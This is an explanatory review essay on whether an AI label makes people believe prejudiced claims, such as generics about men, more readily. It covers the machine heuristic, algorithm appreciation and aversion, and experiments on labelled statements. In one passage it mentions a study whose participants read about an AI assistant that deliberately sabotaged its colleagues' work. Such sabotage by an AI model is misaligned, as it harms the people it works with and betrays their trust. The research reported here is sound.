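# How perceived machine authority changes belief in prejudiced claims

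## What counts as a prejudiced claim, and how belief in one is measured

"Men suppress their feelings" is a claim about a social group. People have long heard such claims, some of them prejudiced, from relatives, teachers and newspapers, and they now also get them from AI systems such as chatbots. Perceived machine authority is a person's readiness to accept a claim because they think a machine made it. Testing whether it makes prejudiced claims easier to believe requires first deciding which claims count as prejudiced and what would show that somebody believes them.

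The sentence about men can take at least four forms (the figures and Daniel are inventions):

1. A generic, which is a sentence about a group with no quantity in it: "Men suppress their feelings."
2. A statistic: "60 per cent of men, and 45 per cent of women, hide their feelings from colleagues."
3. A causal or "by nature" claim: "Men suppress their feelings because they are made that way."
4. A judgement of one person: "Daniel is a man, so he is hiding what he feels."

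A good survey could refute the statistic, but it would not settle the causal claim, since upbringing or fear of ridicule could produce the same 60 per cent. Nor would it settle the claim about Daniel, who may well belong to the other 40. The generic's meaning is less clear, because a listener can hear any of the other three claims in it. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) describes two resulting errors. People move from a weak reading of a generic to a strong one, and from a fact about how often a trait occurs to a belief about the group's nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates the second error with an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, "women are submissive". If most women in some society defer to men because their circumstances leave them little choice, the sentence might pass as true, but it would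 still suggest that women are submissive by nature.

### Prejudiced claims and stereotypes

A prejudiced claim is one that attributes a trait to a social group, or to a person as a member of that group, and is false, unsupported or overgeneralised. A stereotype is a widely shared belief, flattering or unflattering, that members of a group have a certain trait. The two overlap, but a newly invented slander about a group is prejudiced without yet being a stereotype, and a stereotype might turn out to be true.

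Many scholars would reject that last possibility. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that their holders largely shield from counterevidence. Others require only exaggeration. The psychologist Gordon Allport, quoted in Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg's *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), defined a stereotype as an "exaggerated belief" about a category. The dispute has had legal consequences. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), which Beeghly recounts in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the rule rested on no stereotype because mothers plainly have a better chance of forming a bond with the child. Justice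 O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype "may hold true for many, even most, individuals" and still be an impermissible ground for a law.

O'Connor's usage is better for research on belief. If stereotypes are false by definition, nobody can ask how accurate a given stereotype is, and a researcher must settle the facts about a group before calling any belief about it a stereotype. The psychologist Lee Jussim adds, in his chapter *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate*, that social scientists cannot define beliefs about groups as inaccurate and then treat their own beliefs about groups as accurate. Beeghly's later book goes further and, according to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), holds that to stereotype a group is simply to characterize it as a collective entity. That definition is too broad here because it includes any description of a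 group, but it rightly leaves falsity to be checked claim by claim.

The flattering stereotype is one of three hard cases for the definition of a prejudiced claim. "Asians are good at math" counts because it overgeneralises, even though its tone is kind. Such stereotypes can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports experiments by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues in which telling a girl that "boys are really good at this game" made her perform worse at a game she had never played. Gelman and Leslie (2026) propose that even uncontentious generics such as "Girls are great at math" lead children to think of social categories as fundamentally distinct kinds of people.

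A true average is harder to classify when it is applied to an individual. If the invented survey is sound, "60 per cent of men hide their feelings from colleagues" is not prejudiced, but "Daniel hides his feelings" is when his sex is the only evidence, because it states a probability of 0.6 as a fact. Even "Daniel probably hides his feelings" can claim too much. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, separates the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, meaning the range of new cases to which one may legitimately extend it. If the survey covered bankers in one city and Daniel is a nurse in another, the statistic is accurate but does not support the "probably". Listeners may also hear a stronger claim than the speaker makes. Beeghly retells Jussim's story of telling his Jewish parents-in-law, as an example of an accurate stereotype, that Jews are on average richer than other people.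 They accused him of anti-Semitism, and may well have heard his statistic as the generic claim that Jews are rich, which has a long and ugly history.

The remaining case is a false claim held without hostility. The philosopher Endre Begby argues in *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, that families and schools often teach prejudice as plain fact, and that such testimony is evidence, sometimes strong evidence. A child who believes it may be reasonable to do so. The claim is still prejudiced, because the definition concerns the claim and the support for it, not the believer's motives. This matters particularly for machines, because a reader with no ill will towards anybody can pick up a prejudiced belief from a source that is usually right.

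### Why generics resist refutation

Sarah-Jane Leslie, a philosopher whose work connects generics with prejudice, notes that people's acceptance of some generic sentences depends little on how many members of the kind have the trait. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does. They accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. They reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. Leslie suggests that people tolerate a low proportion when the trait is dangerous or characteristic of the kind. She also suggests that they more readily overlook exceptions that merely lack the trait, such as uninfected ticks, than exceptions with a conspicuous alternative trait, such as hardback books.

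If a generic states no proportion, no proportion contradicts it. Stegenga makes the room for manoeuvre precise. Write P(F|G) for the probability that a member of group G has feature F. "Gs are F" can then mean any of the following:

- all Gs are F: P(F|G) = 1
- most are: P(F|G) is above 0.5
- Gs are F more often than some contrast group: the ratio of the two probabilities is above 1
- only Gs are F: P(G|F) = 1
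- at least one G is F: P(F|G) is above 0

In the invented figures, 60% of men and 45% of women suppress their feelings. The claim "men suppress their feelings" is then true if it means "most men do", true if it means men do so more often than women (0.6 / 0.45 = 1.33), and false if it means "all men do". A speaker who meets an objection can retreat to the weaker claim that at least one man does, then return to "most" when no one is objecting.

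People can accept a generic claim on weak evidence, but listeners tend to take it as true of nearly the whole group. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, Cimpian and colleagues told some people what share of an unfamiliar kind of animal had a property. Many accepted the generic when the share was 50 or 30 per cent, and some when it was 10. Other people read the generic and estimated the share, often at 100 per cent.

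A model by Michael Tessler and Noah Goodman explains part of this without assuming any irrationality. In their model, a generic is true if the prevalence *p* exceeds a threshold that neither speaker nor listener knows. A listener who hears the generic multiplies the prior probability of each value of *p* by the chance that the threshold lies below that value. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, that chance is *p* itself. The generic then raises the average estimate of a listener with no idea of the prevalence from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. A listener who already knows that a trait like egg-laying occurs either in no members of a kind or in about half of them ends at about 50 per cent. The estimate a listener forms from a generic therefore depends on their beliefs about comparable groups.

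Researchers disagree about how special generics are. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, collects evidence that earlier work exaggerated the difference between generics and other statements. Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues had found that children and adults were more likely to see the traits of "Zarpies", an invented people, as inborn when a picture book used generics than when it described single Zarpies. Elena Hoicka and colleagues later compared "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" with "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Both sentences led people to expect the next Zarpie to sleep in a tree, and neither made them think the habit inborn. The tick example also does not carry over smoothly to people. Arber Tasimi and colleagues found that striking traits make generics about animals and artefacts easier to accept, but not generics about human groups. In experiments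 with invented creatures, exceptions weakened a striking generic ("glippets love to play with fire") more than a neutral one. The logical point still holds, and so, at least for unfamiliar animals, does the gap between what a speaker needs to make a generic claim and what a listener infers from it. Writing "most men" instead of "men" seems unlikely to remove the harm.

### What experiments measure

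Nobody can observe a belief directly, so experimenters ask people how far they agree with a claim, how true they think it is, or whether they would share it with others. They may also have people make choices about individuals, such as which applicant to hire. These four measures often give different results, so they are not interchangeable.

People can know a stereotype without saying they believe it. In *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”*, 67 participants judged whether a Black or a White man was more likely to commit a crime with a weapon, on a scale from 0 (White man) to 10 (Black man). Their answers averaged 7.42 when they were asked what existing stereotypes implied and 4.79 when they were asked for their own belief. A loosely worded question can easily measure knowledge of a stereotype when the researcher wants to measure belief. Some participants may also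 have kept an unwelcome belief to themselves, which a rating scale cannot detect.

Approval of stereotyping in general also differs from agreement with particular stereotypes. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* compared people's scores on a questionnaire about the acceptability of stereotyping with their agreement with 16 stereotypes, such as that women are warmer than men. Both measures were internally consistent, but the correlation between them was close to zero (0.048). People who disapprove of stereotyping apparently hold about as many stereotypes as people who do not. Direct and indirect measures can also be unrelated. *Age Specificity in Explicit and Implicit Endorsement of Prescriptive Age Stereotypes* reports no significant correlation between what participants said about how young and old people should behave and their results on an implicit test.

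Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, found that people give similar estimates for the share of ducks that lay eggs and the share that are female. But when told only that Quacky is a duck, people were more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. Accepting the generic claim "ducks lay eggs" influenced their judgement about an individual duck beyond the effect of the percentage they believed. An experiment that asks only for percentages would miss this influence, which is what matters for Daniel at a job interview.

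Willingness to share a claim is the weakest measure of belief in it. Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and colleagues (2021) found in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it but little effect on whether they would share it. Some of the gap comes from the wording of the question. Bell and Buchner (2024) found in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* that people's sharing answers separated true claims from false ones better when the question began "to the best of your knowledge" than when it asked whether they would "consider" sharing. Still, the Chinese readers in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had failed to recognise it as false. A change in sharing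 is therefore a reason to suspect a change in belief, but confirming it requires asking people whether they think the claim is true.

### Isolating the source

Suppose a reader sees the claim "men suppress their feelings" in a chatbot's answer and then rates it as truer than she did a week ago. She may believe it more because it came from a machine, perhaps through the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. She may believe it more because it fits her own experience, or because she has seen it before, since repetition alone can raise a statement's perceived truth (psychologists call this the truth effect). Or the answer may have given reasons that would have persuaded her whoever offered them.

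Comparing real chatbot text with real human text will not show whether readers are persuaded by the author or by the words, because machines and people write different things. Zhao and colleagues asked people and two small language models to predict what members of various groups would see in abstract art and inkblots. A classifier then guessed from the predicted words alone which group they were about. For Republicans and Democrats, it was right 65 per cent of the time with human predictions and 90 per cent with those of GPT-4o mini. The model's stereotypes did not match the actual differences between the groups.

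The remedy is to hold the words fixed and change only the stated author. In an invented experiment, 800 readers each see one claim, once, with no reasons attached. Chance decides which claim they see and whether the label names a person or an AI. They rate its truth from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| Claim | Label: written by a person | Label: written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Men suppress their feelings by nature" | 3.1 | 3.4 |
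| "In most countries men die younger than women" | 4.9 | 5.2 |

The difference across a row is the source effect, the change in belief that comes from the stated author alone. It is 0.3 points in both rows, so the AI label in this imaginary example makes both claims slightly more believable and does not favor the prejudiced one. If the gap had been 0.3 in the upper row and zero in the lower, the label would have helped the prejudiced claim in particular. Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. The diagonal gap, from 3.1 to 5.2, is 2.1 points, of which 1.8 come from the content. The result also depends on who "a person" is, because an AI label that raises belief by 0.3 points compared with an anonymous stranger might lower it compared with a professor of psychology.

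### Effect size and null results

Whether 0.3 points is a large difference depends on how much readers' ratings vary. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual answers. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the invented label has a *d* of 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the AI group then gives a higher rating than a random reader from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the weapon study, by contrast, participants rated the stereotype 2.42 points above the midpoint on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75, which gives a *d* of 1.38.

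Small effects are easy to miss. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists. For a *d* of 0.2, a study with 50 readers per label has a power of about 17 per cent, so it would miss a real effect about five times out of six. Raising the power to 80 per cent takes about 390 readers per label, a number the invented experiment reaches by pooling its two rows. Detecting an interaction of the same size with the same power would take about 3,100 readers in all, four times as many, so claims that a label matters "especially" for prejudice deserve suspicion when they are based on a few hundred readers.

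A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore evidence of no effect only if the study could have detected a small one. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. In the study of trait judgements from faces, the 95 per cent interval for the near-zero correlation ran from −0.064 to 0.159, which rules out a strong relation in either direction but not a weak one. The weapon study used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Its participants' professed beliefs were 16.2 times more probable if there was no average lean than if they leaned towards the stereotype, which is positive evidence for no average lean. The study of age stereotypes reported only that its correlations, none above 0.14, were not significant, but detecting a correlation of 0.14 with 80 per cent power takes about 400 people. An experiment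 on AI labels with 50 readers in each group and an observed *d* of 0.1 would have an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.5. The label could have no effect, make readers more sceptical, or have an effect more than twice the size of the one in the table.

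## Why a machine might be taken as an authority

Labeling a claim as AI-generated could plausibly make people believe it more or less. Some people think machines are well informed and impartial, while others think they are bad at anything that concerns people. Psychologists have studied both attitudes, but mostly with tasks far from prejudice, such as guessing weights and forecasting sales, so applying their findings to claims about social groups requires some inference.

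Perceived machine authority is easily confused with several other attitudes. Suppose that Anna, an invented reader, learns from a chatbot that men suppress their feelings. She trusts the chatbot if she is willing to depend on it, for instance by giving it her credit card number. She may like it because it is polite. She may also rely on it out of habit and paste its answers into her emails without asking whether they are true. She could do all of this and still not believe the sentence about men. The chatbot has authority for her only if she takes the fact that a machine produced the sentence as a reason to believe it. Real expertise is different again, since it depends on how often the chatbot is right about such matters, whatever Anna thinks of it. (Whether she ought to defer is a question for philosophical accounts of authority.)

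A machine's output can also gain a kind of authority through delegation and workplace rules, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. A recruiter whose employer requires her to start from a program's ranking of applicants may follow the ranking without believing it, so following a machine's output is poor evidence of belief.

### Competence, objectivity and consensus

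Anna might defer to the chatbot because it seems to know more than she does, to have no stake in the question, or to sum up what is generally known. In the interviews in *When the source is a bot*, one user of Bing Chat, an early AI search assistant, deferred almost entirely for the first reason: "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" About a dozen participants assumed that the chatbot was more objective than people. None assumed the same of Google, where they scrolled through the results and chose what to read. The researchers suspect that the chat format is responsible, because the chatbot writes the answer itself.

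Competence, objectivity and consensus do not support a prejudiced claim equally well. A system trained on many surveys might well give the correct percentage of men who hide their feelings from colleagues, but that figure would not show what Daniel feels. Consensus is even weaker support, because a stereotype is by definition widely shared. If the chatbot has merely summarized what people say about men, Anna has learned only that the stereotype exists.

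People may treat a machine as an authority because it seems objective, but "objective" has more than one meaning. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes how public discussion often presents AI as neutral and unbiased, and cites judges and police officers who defended predictive algorithms on that ground. The paper distinguishes "mechanical objectivity", which means that an outcome follows from standard rules and involves no personal judgement. A program that gave every woman one star fewer than an equally qualified man would be objective in this sense. People who conclude that an outcome is fair or true because no one's opinion affected it are confusing different ideas.

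### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the machine heuristic, a stored rule about machines. On his account, a reminder on the screen that a machine is at work triggers this rule, and the reader applies it to the content without examining the content closely. *Machine heuristic* (2024) turned the idea into a seven-item questionnaire and identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. These groups cover competence and objectivity but not consensus.

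The rule affects only people who hold it. Penn State described an experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim in which an online travel agent, either a machine or a human, asked people for private information. The machine had an advantage among people who believed machines are superior, perhaps because they assumed that a machine does not gossip. For everyone else, the type of agent made no difference. Some people hold an opposite rule, that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied attitudes to the automated moderation of online content and found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. Political ideology and fear of AI also helped predict which rule a person would apply.

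For prejudiced claims, the heuristic predicts that an AI label will raise belief among some readers and have no effect on it or lower it among others. It also predicts that the effect will depend on wording. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which reports two German surveys, cites an experiment by Tandoc, Yao and Wu in which an AI author lost credibility when its writing did not seem objective. The label should therefore do little to raise belief in an openly hostile sentence about men, because such a sentence does not sound like the work of an impartial machine. It should do the most for a claim like "60 per cent of men hide their feelings from colleagues". It might help the generic "men suppress their feelings" nearly as much, since that sentence also sounds factual, even though it gives no figure.

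### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

The best evidence that people prefer a machine's judgement comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure. Some heard that it was the average guess of earlier participants, others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' guesses. Logg and colleagues then computed the weight on advice:

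(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.45 for advice attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 for advice attributed to other people (*d* = 0.42). At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from other participants. The preference also appeared when people forecast songs' ranks on the Billboard chart and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. In the weight task, participants read under both labels that the figure was based on many people's guesses, so consensus alone cannot explain the difference. Participants presumably thought the algorithm had done something more sophisticated than average the guesses, though it had not.

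Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judge even when an algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied it in forecasting, where algorithms outperform people by about 10 per cent on average, according to a review of 136 studies that they cite. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over their own forecasts or another participant's. Those who had not seen it make mistakes chose it more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point out that this finding is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms that later writers have often taken the paper to show.

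In studies of numerical estimates, people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than from a person. If this preference extends to written claims, readers should believe a prejudiced claim more when it is attributed to an AI than to an anonymous stranger. An AI label may not be more persuasive than an expert, since in earlier work by Promberger and Baron, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. The label should also have little effect on belief in familiar stereotypes, such as those about men, because most adults already have an opinion about them, and the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It should have more effect on claims about a group the reader has never met.

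Aversion would protect readers if they could see the machine's mistakes. Readers can check a forecast on a known date, but there is no such date for a generic claim such as "men suppress their feelings". They are more likely to catch the chatbot making a different kind of mistake, such as giving a wrong train time, and then to trust it less on other claims too. People do generalise in this way about misconduct. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found that reading about one AI assistant that deliberately sabotaged its colleagues' work made people think worse of AIs in general, while reading about a named human who did the same did not lower their opinion of humans in general.

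Recent work on chatbots has not settled whether people tend to trust algorithms more or less than humans. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* still presents algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion as opposing accounts of trust. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, though many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it. *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?* cites evidence that labelling content as AI-generated can make people think it is less accurate, whether or not the content is true. We therefore cannot assume that a reader in 2026 thinks of AI as objective.

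### The missing-motive argument

None of these ideas is specific to prejudice. The following argument is:

1. People discount a claim against a group when they think that prejudice led the speaker to make it.
2. A machine seems to have no prejudice, or less of it.
3. So people do not discount the claim, or discount it less, when a machine makes it.

The argument therefore predicts an interaction: an AI label should help prejudiced claims more than other claims.

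The first premise is sensible. A bigot would say that men are cold whether or not it was true, so his saying it is very weak evidence. But the premise applies only when the listener suspects prejudice. Begby's child, who learns a prejudice from parents as plain fact, has no such suspicion for a machine to remove. The label should add the most credibility to claims that people would normally hear from somebody with an obvious grudge.

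Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested the second premise. Their participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because, at the first stage, either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women lower ratings. The wording was otherwise the same. Participants then rated the culprit on scales from 0 to 100, and in a second, larger sample they also rated their own outrage:

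| Rating | Human | Algorithm | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (first sample) | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| Motivated by prejudice (first sample) | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| Outrage (second sample) | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |

The difference in outrage disappeared after controlling for how prejudiced people thought the culprit was. The difference was found again (*d* = 0.26) in a sample of about 1,500 people designed to resemble the British population, and similar experiments on race and age found a difference in the same direction. People attributed a reduced motive to the algorithm, but their rating of 54 out of 100 was still well above zero, which supports only the weaker wording of the second premise.

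It is uncertain whether people see machines as less prejudiced than humans. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had taken the same discriminatory action. Yochanan Bigman worked on both this project and the one it conflicts with, so the conflict is hard to attribute to rival groups of researchers. The conflict suggests that whether people see machines as innocent depends on the case, or on what they have recently heard about AI.

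The conclusion is the hardest part to support, because a person can feel no outrage at a sexist algorithm and still think it is wrong about women. In a further study of the hiring story, Bigman and colleagues asked one question about belief, which was whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement averaged 19.8 out of 100 after discrimination by the algorithm and 19.7 after discrimination by the human. With about 445 answers, the 95 per cent interval for the effect size *d* runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.19, so a moderate effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

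Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found the opposite. People expected algorithms to treat everyone equally, and this expectation led them to endorse the stereotypes behind a discriminatory outcome. Members of stigmatised groups shared the expectation. Participants probably reasoned that if an impartial process rated the women lower, the women might be worse. In the other study, the maths question came after participants had twice rated their outrage at the company, which may have put them on guard against that inference. Both studies concern decisions from which a reader might infer a stereotype. Testing the argument requires giving people a prejudiced sentence and varying only its author, which neither study did.

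If machines are believable because they seem to lack a motive, making them seem more human should suggest a motive and reduce belief. Bigman and colleagues found that describing the algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but left outrage unchanged. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly in two experiments with 2,065 American adults. Lifelike features made politically conservative women rate an unsupported sexist stereotype in a chatbot's answer as more accurate, but had no such effect on liberal women or conservative men. The increase was associated with greater trust in the chatbot, so seeming human may make a machine more believable to some readers, contrary to the missing-motive argument.

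### Who doubts the machine

An obvious reply to the argument is that AI systems learn from human text. Even if a system has no ill will, many of the people who wrote its training text did, and it can repeat a stereotype common in that text whether or not the stereotype is true. A reader who knows this should treat the machine's claim much like gossip from an unknown source.

Knowing about AI does not seem to make people as outraged by algorithmic discrimination as by human discrimination. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, Bigman and colleagues found the largest gap in outrage between the two in people who said they knew most about AI. The sample was small and the employees rated their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated it. A specific reminder of human influence worked better. When participants in another study read that the algorithm came from a firm known for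 its hostility to women, they rated it about as prejudiced as the human (5.05 against 5.10 on a seven-point scale) and were about as outraged. Without that information, the algorithm's prejudice rating was 4.20.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found a similar division. When an AI system justified a decision with a discriminatory reason, people blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself. They can apparently see prejudice in the people behind a machine without seeing it in the machine. This leaves open whether they then doubt what the machine says.

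Information about training data can also make people more critical. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, told 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose face recognition system had made mistakes when admitting new doctors. Where the system had disadvantaged Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospitals if unrepresentative training data was the cause (3.24 against 4.04 out of 7, *d* ≈ 0.5). In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in their own, even when the two sets of decisions were identical.

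Some people are more willing than others to object. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, gave 387 Americans seven imaginary cases in which an AI system treated a friend worse than it treated them, although the two differed only in race or only in gender. Women were more likely than men to say they would question the result (3.71 against 3.45 out of 5 for race, 3.55 against 3.38 for gender), as were people who put the group before the individual and people who disliked uncertainty. Respondents who agreed with statements such as that a man is preferable in a high-level position were also more likely to say they would question gender bias. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that "masculine" values stress merit, but some respondents may have given high answers to everything. The survey also supplied the comparison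 that exposed the bias, whereas Anna has no equally qualified friend to compare when she reads that men suppress their feelings.

The discount may be weakest where a claim looks like a statistic. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti report that members of disadvantaged groups saw human-like stereotyping in algorithms that used skewed data, or stand-ins such as a postcode for race, but not in algorithms that applied real statistical differences between groups. An example of the second kind is a rule that marks women down because they take more leave on average to care for relatives, which repeats the mistake about Daniel.

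## Whether calling a claim AI-generated makes it more believable

Very few experiments have tested whether labeling prejudiced statements as AI-generated changes how much people believe them. The most direct attempt is *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), in which 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with statements about men and women on a scale from 1 to 5.

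Half of the statements came from Google's autocomplete, which offers endings for a half-typed search. Given "men need" in Spanish, it had offered "men need to have sexual relations". "Men suppress their feelings" came from the same place. The other half were accurate statements that people had written, such as "women tend to hold fewer positions of power". Questionnaire A contained 20 statements of each kind and gave no information about their origin. Questionnaire B contained a different 20 of each kind, with a notice that AI had generated some of them. One group answered A and, five days later, B. Another answered them in the opposite order. Together the two groups supplied 58 people who had answered both. (Two further groups each answered only one of the two, plus a set of outdated beliefs, such as that cold weather is the main cause of colds.)

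The notice made no detectable difference to belief in the biased statements. Median agreement was 3.0, the neutral midpoint, with and without the notice (p = 0.192), and the median response time rose only slightly, from 2,929 to 2,970 milliseconds. People took 309 milliseconds longer over the accurate statements when they had seen the notice (3,218 against 2,909, p = 0.011). Their median agreement with these statements also rose, from 4.0 to 5.0, but not significantly.

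The content of the statements affected ratings far more than the notice did. Without any mention of AI, the accurate statements had a median rating of 4.0 and the biased ones 3.0. The test statistic was zero, which means that every participant whose ratings of the two kinds differed rated the accurate ones higher. Still, readers were on the whole undecided about the biased statements, which were crude generalisations about men and women, rather than rejecting them.

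Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing, but their data give little support for this. People spent the same time on the biased statements in both conditions, and the only change in timing was that they read more slowly when AI was involved.

### What 58 pairs can show

The notice was a weak AI label because it didn't identify which statements came from AI. A reader who finds machines especially believable would have had to guess which statements to believe more. If she thought each statement was equally likely to come from a machine or a person, any effect of the notice would be about half that of a clear label.

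The notice also appeared only with questionnaire B. Swapping the order of the questionnaires controls for practice and boredom, but it cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of B's wording. If the biased statements in B were less plausible than those in A, the notice could have raised belief and still left the median at 3.0. The wording could also explain the 309-millisecond slowing, since longer sentences take longer to read, and Serrano and colleagues mention length and word choice as possible causes. The slowing was also significant only in the group that answered B second. Giving half the participants the notice with A and the other half the notice with B would have separated the effect of the notice from that of the wording.

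Then there is the number of people. When the same people answer under both conditions, a study with *n* pairs has 80 per cent power to detect an effect of about

d = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n = 2.80 / √58 ≈ 0.37

Here 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 is the extra distance a true effect needs to clear that cut-off four times out of five. The *d* is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 196 pairs. If the vagueness of the notice halved the effect, the study could reliably detect it only if a clear label would have produced a *d* of at least about 0.74, and label effects that large are rare in this literature.

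With 58 pairs, a p-value of 0.192 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.17 in one direction or the other, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.09 to 0.43. The unchanged median does not narrow this down, because it would stay at 3 even if everybody who had answered 1 now answered 2. So the experiment makes it unlikely that a vague mention of AI strongly changes belief in sexist generalisations, but it cannot rule out a modest change. It provides even less evidence about the effect of a label attached to one particular sentence.

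### Other evidence on stereotypes

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four experiments in which people looked at six AI-generated images and then answered a question that measured bias. Only some saw a set made to be inclusive. The experimenters told some viewers that AI had generated the images and others that an artist had produced them. On all four questions, people who had seen the inclusive images showed less bias than a comparison group of 135 who had seen none. Being told that the images came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference.

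The experimenters conclude that the effect was due entirely to the content of the images. That is a little strong for a non-significant difference, but the results match those for the autocomplete statements, which showed a clear effect of content and no visible effect of source. Unlike a sentence, though, a picture asserts nothing, so a viewer has less reason to ask who is speaking and whether to believe them.

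The evidence that a machine can lend support to a stereotype comes from studies in which participants are told about a decision. In a preprint, Bigman and colleagues told 481 people in the United States and Canada about a credit card company that gave immigrants from Central and South America lower limits than US citizens with the same age, job and salary. A machine-learning algorithm set the limits in one version, and a mid-level employee set them in the other. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements, including "it can take time for immigrants to learn financial responsibility". Agreement was slightly higher after the algorithm's decision (3.02 against 2.84, *d* = 0.18), but the difference just missed significance on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.054). Participants also saw the algorithm as less biased than the employee (*d* = 0.38), and the difference in agreement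 disappeared after controlling for this perception.

This result fits the missing-motive argument, but it is fragile. The statements were mild enough to accept without hostility to immigrants, and an interval for the effect runs from about zero to 0.36. The journal version by Bigman and colleagues does not include this study among the eight it reports. Their question about women and maths, asked after the hiring story, had shown no difference. Bonezzi and Ostinelli did find endorsement of stereotypes, which they attribute to a belief that algorithms ignore individual differences and apply the same rules to everyone. That belief is about how machines make decisions, so it may have little effect when a chatbot simply remarks that men suppress their feelings, since the remark doesn't seem to result from a procedure.

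### A label that readers noticed and believed

Experiments on other topics have used clearer labels and many more readers. They apply to prejudiced claims only by analogy, but they give better evidence of how a label can affect readers' response to the same text.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes or allowing research into geoengineering. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four arguments. The researchers told a third of the readers that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, another third that a policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author. All the readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

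The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Most readers believed the label they saw (94.6 per cent for the AI label and 89.3 per cent for the human expert label). But the AI label changed the persuasive effect by only −1.04 points compared with the human expert label (95 per cent interval −2.89 to 0.80) and by 0.11 points compared with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

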